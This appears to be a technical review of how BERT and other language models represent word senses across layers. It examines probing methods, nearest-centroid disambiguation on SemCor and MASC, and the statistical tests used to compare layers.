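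| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 73.7 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 83.1 |

The scores never fall from one layer to the next, but most of the gain comes early. Layer 2 scores 4.3 points higher than layer 1, and about two thirds of the total improvement comes by layer 5. Layers 11 and 12 together add 0.3 points. According to Ethayarajh, the vectors keep becoming more context-specific up to the last layer, so most of what changes in the last two layers must concern something other than these classes.

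For comparison, Zhao and colleagues replaced BERT's vector with the average of the input embeddings of all the word pieces in the sentence. This crude baseline scored 67.0, better than layer 1 but worse than layer 2. Layer 12 scored 16 points higher than the baseline.

Nearby words supplied most of the useful context. When BERT was given only the target word, the deeper layers did about as badly as the shallower ones. Adding the first two to four words on each side produced the largest improvements. In a sentence that begins "The Azande speak Zande", the word "speak" is enough to show that "Zande" is a language and not a people.

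The steady rise may not carry over to dictionary senses. About 62% of the test cases are places, people or organisations, and the test words have only 1.8 classes each on average, which means many of them aren't ambiguous. Telling a company from a fruit is also much easier than choosing among the senses of "run".

### Occurrences of a single sense

In *Lost in Context?*, Wang and Zhang (2022) averaged the cosines between occurrences of the same word in the same sense, using about 274,000 labelled words from SemCor and another sense-labelled corpus. In BERT-base, this similarity is high in the bottom layers, lower in the middle and higher again in the upper layers, with a slight drop at the end. Wang and Zhang attribute the high start to shared spelling, the dip in the middle to syntactic information, and the later rise to semantic information.

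In BERT's last layer, occurrences of the same word in the same sense had an average cosine similarity of 0.67. The average was 0.62 for different words with the same sense, such as "levels" and "strata" in some contexts, and 0.47 for random words. The vectors reflect the sense, but more than two thirds of the 0.67 is similarity that any two words would have. In GPT-2, the averages were 0.99 for the same sense and 0.97 for random words, so almost all of the similarity is of this kind.

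Sentence length and word position also matter. Vectors for the same sense of a word were more alike in short sentences than in long ones, and most alike when the word came first in both sentences. For pairs at the same position in their sentences, the similarity above the random baseline was 0.42 for first words and about 0.2 for later words. When Wang and Zhang put "She said:" or just a quotation mark before the text, the figure for the words that had been first fell to between 0.31 and 0.32.

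This extra similarity can hide a difference in meaning. In the Word-in-Context test, a program has to decide whether a word means the same in two sentences. Using a cosine threshold on BERT's last layer, Wang and Zhang got 67.9% right in general but only 53.5% when the word opened both sentences. Over the whole test, the last layer scored highest, at 66.9%, and the other layers scored between 63.5% and 65.9%.

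### Word position and sentence length

In *Where exactly does contextualization in a PLM happen?*, Vijayakumar, Ostermann and colleagues (2023) gave BERT-base two short sentences for each of 29 ambiguous words, with a different sense in each sentence. The ambiguous word always followed an opening "The", as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief". They compared the word's vectors after attention, inside the feed-forward step, and at the end of each layer. The end-of-layer vector is the contextual vector that the other studies use.

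Averaged over all layers, the vectors for two senses of a word had a cosine similarity of 0.63 after attention and 0.86 at the end of the layer. The attention outputs had almost no similarity to the word's input embedding (0.008), while the vectors at the end of the layer had a similarity of 0.52. This is consistent with the effect of residual connections, which add the vector from the layer below back in and so make the two occurrences more alike. The similarity between the senses was lowest around layer 9 and rose again in the top layers.

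A follow-up, *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2024), added 114 words in longer sentences from news and Wikipedia, with the target word in any position. In these sentences, the vectors from the three steps changed in different ways across the layers. Vijayakumar and colleagues concluded that Ethayarajh's finding of greater dissimilarity in the upper layers holds only for short contexts.

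The evidence is too limited for that. The two sets of sentences differ in length, word position, vocabulary and source, and each word contributes only one pair. Vijayakumar and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the sense. On the short sentences, the middle and upper layers did best, but only about 12 of the 58 sentences were used for testing. On the longer ones, the classifiers did very poorly. That set has one sentence per sense, so unless different words share a label, the classifiers were tested on senses that were missing from their training data. On a third set, with 34,879 examples, accuracy was about the same at every layer, possibly because some senses were far more common than others.

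### Whether the results conflict

These studies mostly measure different things. Ethayarajh's curve mixes S and D, Wang and Zhang's contains only S, and Vijayakumar and colleagues' comparison of two senses contains only D. Zhao and colleagues' classifiers need not be affected by variation unrelated to their classes, so vectors can keep moving apart up to the last layer while the class scores rise and then level off.

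The studies disagree about the top of the network. Three found that a word's vectors become more alike again there, but Ethayarajh's corrected curve has no such rise. Similarity rose in *Lost in Context?* and in the study that used short sentences about newspapers and the like, and Garí Soler and Apidianaki saw self-similarity peak at layer 11. They took the peak as confirmation of the "token reconstruction" that Voita and colleagues had found in a smaller network.

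All three rises are in raw cosines, so anisotropy could produce them. The vectors of random words also become more similar in BERT's upper layers, and layer 11, where Garí Soler and Apidianaki found their peak, is much more anisotropic than layer 12. The peak is therefore weak evidence that BERT recovers the word's identity. Comparing Wang and Zhang's same-sense curve with one for random words at each layer would show how much of its rise is specific to the sense.

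The same question arises for newer models. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between two meanings of a word in left-to-right models. For unrelated meanings, the typical distances were:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
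| GPT-2 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

A control experiment compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama the distances were much smaller, between 0.11 and 0.22, so word order alone doesn't explain the separation. But because the reordered sentences share all their words, the control can't distinguish a change of sense from a change of topic.

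Scott and colleagues doubt that anisotropy explains the late decline, because earlier work found anisotropy strongest in the middle layers of left-to-right models. But Ethayarajh found that it increases most steeply near the top of GPT-2, and *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that random words become more alike again towards the last layers in most of the Llama models it tested. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that the decline is real in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*. According to Scott and colleagues, this paper corrected for anisotropy and still found that the separation of meanings in Llama and Qwen rises and then falls back in the late layers.

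The size of the cosines matters less than their order when choosing a sense. If anisotropy raises the cosines of "mouse" with its animal and device centroids by the same amount, the same centroid is still nearer.

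## Early evidence that BERT separates senses, and a subspace that holds them

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, tested whether BERT's vectors separate dictionary senses. Nearest-centroid classification on those vectors scored slightly above the best earlier system in their comparison, and a trained projection raised the score again, most of all in the earlier layers. They also reported that accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer, yet a later study cites the same paper for the opposite. (The conference version lists Emily Reif first, which is why some authors cite it as Reif et al.)

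### Clusters of meaning

Coenen and colleagues built a tool that takes a word, finds 1,000 Wikipedia sentences that contain it, runs them through BERT-base, and plots the word's vectors from any chosen layer in two dimensions. It uses UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring vectors close together. The plot for "die" has three well-separated clusters for three of its meanings, and within one of them the sentences are roughly ordered by how many people died. In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) saw similar clusters for the senses of "bank" in BERT-large, and much less separation in ELMo.

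*Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*, the notes that accompany the paper, describes how the maps change with depth. At layer 1, the vectors of words with a single sense, such as "happy", lie along a spiral that follows the word's position in the sentence, while those of "class" already form groups by meaning. The middle layers often have more separate clusters than the last ones. Coenen and colleagues guessed that the later layers might lose some information in favour of another task. They also noted that attention near the top goes mostly to the special markers around the text, which might make the clusters merge.

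These are impressions from individual words, and a flat map of 768 dimensions inevitably distorts some distances.

### The first scores

For a quantitative test, Coenen and colleagues built centroids for the 33,362 senses in SemCor and ran the nearest-centroid classifier on the standard test set. They assigned words missing from SemCor their most frequent sense. They took the procedure from *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), the paper that introduced ELMo.

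| Method | F1, as Coenen and colleagues list it |
|---|---|
| Most frequent sense | 64.8 |
| ELMo | 70.1 |
| BERT-base | 71.1 |
| BERT-base with a trained projection | 71.5 |

The ELMo figure is probably a mistake. The ELMo paper reports 69.0 for the model's upper layer and 67.4 for its lower one, and Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues also give ELMo 69.0. The 70.1 in the ELMo paper is the score of an older system built specifically for WSD with hand-crafted features. BERT therefore led ELMo by about two points and the older system by one.

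### Did accuracy rise through every layer?

Coenen and colleagues describe the classifier's accuracy as "monotonically increasing through the layers" and repeat this in their notes, but they give no table of scores by layer. They report only one score for the test without a projection, 71.1.

Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues read the paper by Coenen and colleagues differently. They summarize the usual view, in which lower layers stay close to the input embeddings and upper layers fit the training task, then cite the paper as having shown that this relation "is not monotonic" for word senses. They also report that their own results agree with the paper's in showing that lower layers are less effective for disambiguation than upper ones. That agreement fits either reading, since performance can rise through most of the layers and still fall at the end.

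Coenen and colleagues found more clusters in the middle layers, and their trained projection helped more at earlier layers. These observations could have suggested an accuracy curve that falls at some point. Neither contradicts their statement about accuracy, because the clusters come from maps and the benefit comes from vectors transformed by the trained projection. Two sources may also have been confused with each other. In a later paper, Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados attribute a similar point to a different 2019 study, by Nelson Liu and colleagues. That point is that Transformer layers do not become steadily more specialized for the training task with depth.

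The later paper also has figures that allow a partial check. It compares the last two layers of BERT-base on the standard test set:

| Version of BERT-base | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Cased (keeps capital letters) | 72.9 | 72.1 |
| Uncased (converts text to lower case) | 73.5 | 73.5 |

In the cased model, the last layer gets about 58 more of the 7,253 test words wrong than the layer below it. In the uncased model, the two layers have the same score to one decimal place, so scores could still rise or hold steady at every layer. Coenen and colleagues say only that they tested "BERT-base", not whether it was cased or uncased.

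The methods also differ. Coenen and colleagues' default sense is the same at every layer, so it shrinks the differences between layers' scores but cannot reverse them. Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados instead filled the gaps in SemCor with centroids inferred from related WordNet senses, which could affect some layers more than others. However, on restricted MASC, which needs neither remedy, layer 12 scores below layer 11 in both versions.

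The citation therefore does not match what Coenen and colleagues reported, although its claim about BERT is better supported than theirs. The steady rise they described may have been real in their setting, but they gave no scores for each layer, so it is weak evidence that the last layer is best.

### A projection trained on senses

Cosine weights every direction in a layer's space equally, whether or not it relates to meaning. Coenen and colleagues suspected that some directions matter more than others for word senses. For syntax, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had already found a linear transformation of BERT's vectors after which the squared distance between two words roughly matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree.

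For senses, the transformation multiplies each 768-dimensional vector x by a matrix B and produces a vector with m dimensions:

x′ = Bᵀx

Training starts from a random B and adjusts it to lower a loss, which is roughly

L(B) = D′ − S′

D′ is the average cosine for different senses after projection, and S′ is the average cosine for the same sense after projection. The loss falls when occurrences of one sense move together or occurrences of different senses move apart.

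With this loss alone, training mostly pushed apart clusters that were already well separated, which does not help with the difficult cases. Coenen and colleagues therefore clamped the cosines, so that a value more than 0.1 away from its average before training counted as exactly 0.1 away. For example, if the average for different senses was 0.50 before training, a pair with a cosine of 0.20 counts as 0.40. Separating that pair further does not lower the loss, but separating a pair at 0.48 still does. They tried limits between 0.05 and 0.2 and found that 0.1 worked best.

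The training data came from SemCor, restricted to words with at least two senses that each occurred at least twice. This left 8,542 of the 33,362 senses. As a control, Coenen and colleagues also projected the vectors with random matrices of the same shape. The table gives the accuracy for the last layer of BERT-base, where the vectors without any projection scored 71.1:

| Dimensions kept (m) | Trained projection | Random projection | Difference |
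|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

A trained projection to 128 dimensions, a sixth of the original, scores as well as the full vector. This is the main evidence that sense information occupies a smaller subspace.

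Random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors as long as enough dimensions remain, and with 128 dimensions they lose only about a point and a half. Almost any projection to that size would therefore keep most of the score. The evidence for a special subspace is the difference between the trained and random columns, which grows as the number of dimensions falls and the choice of directions matters more. At 16 dimensions, the trained projection barely beats the most-frequent-sense baseline of 64.8 and the random one falls below it, so the subspace cannot be very small.

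The improvement over the original vectors is much less impressive. The best of the seven sizes scores 71.52, which is 0.42 points higher, or about 30 more words correct on the standard test.

Coenen and colleagues also proposed that syntax and word sense occupy separate, complementary subspaces. They multiplied the sense matrix A and the syntax matrix B as AᵀB and ABᵀ, and found that the singular values of the products fell to zero faster than those of A or B alone. They took this as a sign that the two subspaces are orthogonal. One of the paper's 2019 NeurIPS reviewers found the word-sense results convincing but saw little evidence for the separate subspaces.

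The doubt is reasonable, because singular values can fall faster without orthogonality. If A and B were the same diagonal matrix, with singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, their product would have singular values of 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. These fall faster even though the two subspaces are identical. If the subspaces were orthogonal, the relevant product would be zero.

### Larger gains in the earlier layers

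The trained projection helped the earlier layers much more than the last one. Coenen and colleagues concluded that those layers hold more semantic information than plain distances suggest.

A small invented example shows how cosine can miss it. Suppose that in a lower layer, the first number in each vector for "mouse" depends on the word's position in the sentence and the second on its sense. The labelled data has one sentence per sense:

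- Animal, early in the sentence: (4, 1)
- Device, late in the sentence: (−4, −1)

A new sentence about the animal has "mouse" near the end, which gives the vector (−4, 1). Its cosine is −0.88 with the animal centroid and 0.88 with the device centroid, so the classifier wrongly picks the device. The error occurs because the first number, which reflects position, outweighs the second, which reflects sense. A projection that keeps only the second number turns the animal centroid into 1, the device centroid into −1 and the new vector into 1, so the classifier picks the animal.

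With many labelled sentences per sense, differences in position would mostly average out of the centroids. But SemCor has fewer than seven labelled occurrences per sense on average, and many senses have only one or two. The spiral that Coenen and colleagues saw at layer 1 also suggests that position accounts for much of the variation there.

If accuracy without a projection rises with depth in a layer sweep, part of the rise may come from sense information becoming more prominent in the vectors, and only the rest from new information about the context. A low score for layer 3, for example, would not mean that layer 3 lacks the information to distinguish an animal from a device.

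### Joining two senses in one sentence

If context determines where a word's vector lies, a misleading context should move that vector. Coenen and colleagues tested this with 25,096 pairs of sentences from SemCor that use the same word in different senses. One pair contains the phrases "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", where the second "went" means entering a state.

They first gave BERT-base each sentence separately and compared the word's vector with two centroids, one for its actual sense and one for the sense in the other sentence. The similarity ratio is the first cosine divided by the second:

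r = cos(v, matching centroid) / cos(v, opposing centroid)

A ratio below 1 means the vector is closer to the wrong sense. They then joined the two sentences with "and" and measured again.

| Last layer of BERT-base | Separate sentences | Joined sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Closer to the wrong sense | 2.43% | 8.23% |
| Average ratio, after trained projection | 1.88 | 1.58 |
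| Closer to the wrong sense, after trained projection | 2.27% | 7.31% |

Joining the sentences lowered the average ratio at every layer and more than tripled the errors in the last layer. The trained projection raised the ratios considerably, as expected from a loss that pushes different senses apart, but joining the sentences still more than tripled the errors.

The error rates are low compared with those on the standard test, partly because there are only two candidates. The test sentences also come from SemCor, the source of the centroids. If a sense occurs only once there, its centroid is the vector from the test sentence, so an error is impossible. Joining the sentences changes the vector and removes this advantage. This could account for some of the rise, but probably not all of it, since adding a random sentence left the ratios unchanged.

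Coenen and colleagues inferred that a word's vector absorbs meaning from all its neighbours "indiscriminately", even across the boundary between unrelated statements. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the joined sentence differs from a random one both in repeating the word and in having a topic that fits the other sense. Attention between the two occurrences of "went" might be enough to draw their vectors together. Adding a sentence that fits the other sense but doesn't contain the word could show whether topic alone has an effect.

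### What a trained probe can establish

A probe trained on labels may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the vectors contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. In their control task for parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary receives one of 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence. "Mouse" might always be 17 and "sofa" always 4. The labels have no linguistic logic, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

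selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo with a linear probe and with a small neural network that has one hidden layer:

| ELMo layer | Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1 | Neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| 2 | Neural network | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

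The neural network gains almost nothing on the real task but memorizes far better, so its high accuracy reveals less about the vectors. More relevant here, layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that probes there use it as a shortcut.

The same could apply to the sense projection. The input word is also easier to identify from BERT's earlier layers, so a matrix trained on those layers might learn directions that suit particular words in SemCor, as well as directions that reflect sense in general. The random projections do not rule this out, because they show the effect of removing dimensions but are not trained on sense labels. A better control would be to train the projection on shuffled sense labels, or to train it on some words and test it on others.

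*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that vectors cannot contain information about random labels. Each label depends only on the word, so a vector that identifies the word contains what is needed to look up the label. The paper tested a method that uses a learned prompt to get the answer from a language model. The method scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By this gap, it would have been the least selective method in the study, although another test there indicated the opposite.

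*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule then scores worse, even if it ends up accurate.

Researchers still use controls of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes at every layer after shuffling the labels between sequences. On a task with nested brackets, the control probes scored about 24%, no better than guessing from position alone, while probes trained on the correct labels reached 100%.

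Another response is to train nothing. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, avoided learned probes for this reason, and Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues warn that such probes can make it harder to study the model's original space. A nearest-centroid classifier only averages vectors, so it cannot stretch or rotate the space to suit the task. The most-frequent-sense baseline also provides a check on memorization in WSD, because a system that recognized each word but ignored its context could do no better than this baseline.

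The drawback of an untrained test is that it counts every difference between vectors, relevant or not. For example, Mickus and colleagues found that residual connections carry part of the input embedding's segment vector through to BERT's last layer. Two occurrences of "mouse" with the same sense can therefore lie further apart just because one was in the first segment and the other in the second. A trained projection could learn to ignore that difference, but a centroid test uses the vectors unchanged.

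## Testing every layer on a restricted corpus

Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues ran the nearest-centroid test on each layer of BERT-base and BERT-large, using only test words whose correct sense has labelled examples in SemCor. A follow-up by Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados published many of the scores. In both models, the second-to-last layer scored best. The drop at BERT-large's last layer is unlikely to be due to chance, but some smaller dips in lower layers could be.

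### The procedure

The centroids come from SemCor and the test words from MASC, the Manually Annotated Sub-Corpus, a collection of American English texts. For each layer ℓ, starting with layer 0:

1. Run the SemCor sentences through the frozen model and take the layer-ℓ vector of every labelled word, averaged over its pieces.
2. For each sense s, compute the centroid μ(s, ℓ) = (1/N) Σ cᵢ(ℓ) from its N labelled occurrences.
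3. Run the MASC sentences through the same model and take the layer-ℓ vector c(ℓ) of each test word.
4. List the candidates, which are all senses with a centroid that belong to the test word's dictionary form and part of speech. "Mice" and "mouse" therefore have the same candidates.
5. Choose the candidate with the highest cosine, cos(c(ℓ), μ(s, ℓ)).
6. Compare the choice with the label in MASC, and compute F1 over all test words.

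Every test word receives an answer, so a layer's F1 is the share of words answered correctly. Choosing the layer on MASC lets researchers report its score on the standard test set, which played no part in the choice.

### Why most of MASC had to go

SemCor has examples for only about a sixth of WordNet's senses, and many words in MASC have a sense that SemCor lacks. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues removed every sentence that contained such a word. This left 14,645 of the 113,518 annotations, or 13%.

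The removed words would have made the layers harder to compare by shrinking the differences between them. If MASC uses "mouse" for the device and SemCor uses it only for the animal, the device sense has no centroid, so the classifier is wrong at every layer. If SemCor doesn't contain "mouse" at all, the usual default is the word's most frequent sense, which is also the same at every layer.

Inferring the missing centroids from WordNet is riskier because two missing senses of one word can end up with identical vectors, which cosine similarity cannot distinguish. When Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados need a vector for every sense, they infer the missing ones in up to three steps. They first average the centroids of the other words in the same synset. If there are none, they average the senses under the same more general concept, which for the device sense of "mouse" would be other electronic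 devices. If that also fails, they average everything in the sense's broad category, which is one of 45.

Inferred centroids may also work better at some layers than at others, which can change the ranking. In this invented example, 80% of the test words have a centroid from SemCor and 20% don't:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Words with a SemCor centroid | 75 | 72 |
| Other words, most frequent sense | 60 | 60 |
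| Total with most frequent sense | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Other words, inferred centroids | 40 | 60 |
| Total with inferred centroids | 68.0 | 69.6 |

Using the default sense reduces layer A's lead from 3 points to 2.4. Using the inferred centroids puts layer A behind, even though it does better on everything that has examples in SemCor.

Something like this seems to have happened with an uncased version of BERT-large trained by masking whole words instead of word pieces. On restricted MASC, its layer 17 scored 72.7 and the sum of its last four layers scored 71.5. On the standard test set, where Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados used inferred centroids, layer 17 scored 65.4 and the sum scored 72.9. The texts also differ, but that is unlikely to explain why layer 17 scored about seven points lower on the standard test set while the sum scored about one point higher.

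### The scores by layer

The follow-up gives these F1 scores for the original cased BERT-large, rounded to whole points:

| Layers | F1 in order |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 53, 58, 62, 63, 65 |
| 5–9 | 67, 68, 68, 69, 70 |
| 10–14 | 71, 71, 71, 71, 72 |
| 15–19 | 72, 71, 72, 73, 72 |
| 20–24 | 73, 74, 75, 75, 72 |

Most of the improvement comes by layer 10, which scores 18 points above layer 0. The next nine layers stay between 71 and 73, with dips from layer 15 to layer 16 and from layer 18 to layer 19. Scores then climb to 75 at layers 22 and 23 before falling to 72 at layer 24, about the level of layer 14.

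To one decimal place, BERT-large scores highest at layer 23, with 74.7. BERT-base cased scores highest at layer 11, with 72.5. In both models, the best layer is the second-to-last.

Many WSD systems add up the vectors of BERT's last four layers, a convention that goes back to experiments by BERT's creators on a different task, finding names in text. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues concluded that the convention is "sensible, even if not optimal". In BERT-large, the last four layers include the three best ones, but also the much weaker layer 24. On restricted MASC, the sum scores 73.8 in BERT-large, against 74.7 for layer 23 alone, and 71.6 in BERT-base, against 72.5 for layer 11. Both gaps are 0.9 points, or about 130 words. They probably overstate the advantage of the single layers slightly, because the best layer was chosen and scored on the same words.

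### How much could be chance

A different selection of test words would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. If each item is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n items is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 73% on 14,645 words has a standard error of √(0.73 × 0.27 / 14,645) = 0.0037, or about 0.4 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from about 72.3% to 73.7%.

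The simplest way to estimate the error in the difference between two layers is to treat their scores as independent and combine their errors, which gives √(0.37² + 0.37²) = 0.52 points. By this method, a difference is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is about one point or more.

The dips at layers 16 and 19 may be noise, because they are near that limit and rounding hides their true size. A drop from 72 to 71 could be from 71.6 to 71.4 or from 72.4 to 70.6.

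The last fall, from layer 23 to layer 24, is clearly larger. Layer 23 scored 74.7 and layer 24 scored between 71.5 and 72.5, which rounds to 72, so the fall is between 2.2 and 3.2 points. That is four to six times the standard error of the difference, and layer 24 gets roughly 320 to 470 more words wrong.

This calculation assumes that the test words are independent, which they aren't. A writer who uses "mouse" for the device in one paragraph probably means the device in the next, so a layer tends to get both right or both wrong. Miller handles such groups with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how far the scores within a group move together:

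SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ over groups Σ over pairs i ≠ j (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is 1 if word i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and s̄ is the average of the sᵢ. On three language-model tests, the clustered error was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the simple one. The largest ratio comes from a reading test with about 16 questions per passage.

Nobody has published the corresponding factor for restricted MASC. With a factor of 1.9, the standard error of a difference would be about 1 point, less than half the fall at layer 24. With a factor of 3.05, the standard error would be 1.6 points, and the fall would no longer be clearly beyond chance. The evidence for the fall would therefore be weak only if the words were as closely related as questions about a single passage and we ignored the fact that all the layers were tested on the same words.

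### Comparing two layers word by word

Because every layer sees the same words, there is no need to treat the scores as independent. Some words are easy for both layers and some are hard for both, and these say nothing about which layer is better. Only the words on which the layers disagree matter. If b words are right only at the first layer and c words are right only at the second, the scores differ by (b − c)/n. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for this situation, uses:

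χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two layers were equally good, a value above 3.84 would come up by chance only about 5% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how often the layers disagree, which the published scores don't reveal. The table shows the value of χ² for several differences in score on 14,645 words, first if the layers disagree on 4% of them and then if they disagree on 20%:

| Difference | Net words | 4% (586 words) | 20% (2,930 words) |
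|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 44 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 point | 146 | 36.4 | 7.3 |
| 2.2 points | 322 | 176.9 | 35.4 |

A paired test could therefore show that a one-point dip is real, although the unpaired calculation left it in doubt. Neighbouring layers probably agree on most words, since the residual connections carry much of each vector upwards unchanged. A dip of 0.3 points would remain uncertain even with very high agreement.

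Pairing helps even when comparing two different models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that McNemar's test typically needed 2.15 times fewer items than an unpaired comparison, with a range of 1.3 to 5.4 times fewer across the pairs. The gain follows 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Scores from neighbouring layers of one model should correlate more strongly than scores from separate models, so the gain should be larger.

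McNemar's test still assumes independent words. To allow for related words as well, one can take the difference dᵢ between two layers on each word (1, 0 or −1) and add up the deviations within each document before squaring them. In Miller's version, this gives:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ over documents ( Σ over words (dᵢ − d̄) )² )

A sweep also involves many comparisons, and some may look significant by luck. Comparing each layer of BERT-large with the next takes 24 tests. If all the layers were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The tests are not independent, and this usually lowers the chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models with six comparisons between them and found at least one false alarm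 in 19% of runs, compared with the 26% expected from independent tests.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 24 comparisons, χ² has to exceed about 9.5 instead of 3.84. In the table above, a one-point dip is then significant if the layers disagree on 4% of the words but not if they disagree on 20%, while a fall of 2.2 points is significant in both cases. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 differences looked significant before correction, and only three did afterward.

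All of these methods need a record of which words each layer got right. The published tables give only totals.

### Common senses and short sentences

The restriction makes the comparison cleaner, but the remaining words are not typical. Each has a sense that occurs in SemCor, and rare senses are the most likely to be missing there. The sweep might therefore not reveal that a layer is good at common senses but poor at rare ones.

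In earlier work on the same two corpora, *Semi-supervised Word Sense Disambiguation with Neural Models*, Yuan, Richardson and colleagues (2016) trained a centroid classifier on SemCor, using an older type of language model, and tested it on all ambiguous words in MASC. Its F1 was 79.9, but its macro F1, which counts rare classes as much as common ones, was only 65.6. When they built the centroids from dictionary examples that covered every sense, the two scores were almost the same, 78.6 and 78.0. They attributed the first gap to SemCor's poor coverage of rare words and senses.

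*Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) reports that the best commercial language models now match specialized disambiguation systems but still often misclassify a word's less common senses.

Removing whole sentences adds another bias. If SemCor covers 80% of the annotations in MASC, and coverage is independent from word to word, a sentence with one annotated word has an 80% chance of surviving, one with five has a 33% chance, and one with ten 11%. The surviving sentences therefore tend to have few annotated words, and are probably shorter than average. Wang and Zhang compared occurrences of a single sense and found that sentence length affects BERT's vectors. Removing whole sentences was also unnecessary, since a word with a known sense can be scored even if its neighbours have none.

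### Words that no layer can get wrong

The restriction guarantees that the correct sense is among the candidates. If SemCor contains only one sense of a word, that sense is the only candidate, so the prediction is correct at every layer. This applies to words with a single sense in WordNet and to ambiguous words whose other senses never occur in SemCor. Neither paper mentions removing such words.

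They would help explain why layer 0 scores as high as 53. Layer 0 has no information about the neighbouring words, so a prediction from it is little more than a guess among the candidates, though the word's position or form, such as a plural, may help slightly.

If a share m of the test words has only one candidate, and a(ℓ) is the accuracy of layer ℓ on the rest, the score is:

s(ℓ) = m + (1 − m) a(ℓ)

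If m were 30%, for example, a score of 74.7 at layer 23 would mean 63.9% on words with more than one candidate, and a score of 72 at layer 24 would mean 60.0%. The 2.7-point fall in the overall score would then be a 3.9-point fall on those words. Words with one candidate raise every layer's score and shrink the differences between layers, but they cannot change which layer is best.

### Where the labels came from

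*A Large Corpus for Supervised Word-Sense Disambiguation* (Evans and Yuan, 2017) reports that five raters labelled each word in MASC with a sense from the New Oxford American Dictionary rather than from WordNet. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.869. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and researchers usually regard 0.80 as good. Google then supplied tables for converting the dictionary's senses to WordNet's. People made the table for 2,200 words, and an algorithm made a larger one.

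Yuan and colleagues used only the dictionary's broad "core" senses, of which an annotated word in MASC has about four. WordNet often divides a meaning more finely, as with its two kinds of celestial "star". Where one broad sense corresponds to several narrow ones, the narrow sense was assigned by the conversion rather than by a person who had read the sentence. Some of BERT's errors on MASC may therefore be errors in the labels. These would lower every layer's score, and there is no obvious reason they would favour layer 23 over layer 24.

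The sweep used the version of MASC in *UFSAC* (Vial, Lecouteux and Schwab, 2018), which put English sense-labelled corpora into one format with WordNet 3.0 senses. Its table for MASC lists 49,263 nouns, 40,325 verbs, 25,016 adjectives and no adverbs. That is about twice as many adjectives as Yuan and colleagues counted, so some adverbs may have been labelled as adjectives. The mix of parts of speech affects the scores, because on the standard test set BERT-base gets 85.8 on adverbs, 74.0 on nouns and 61.7 on verbs.

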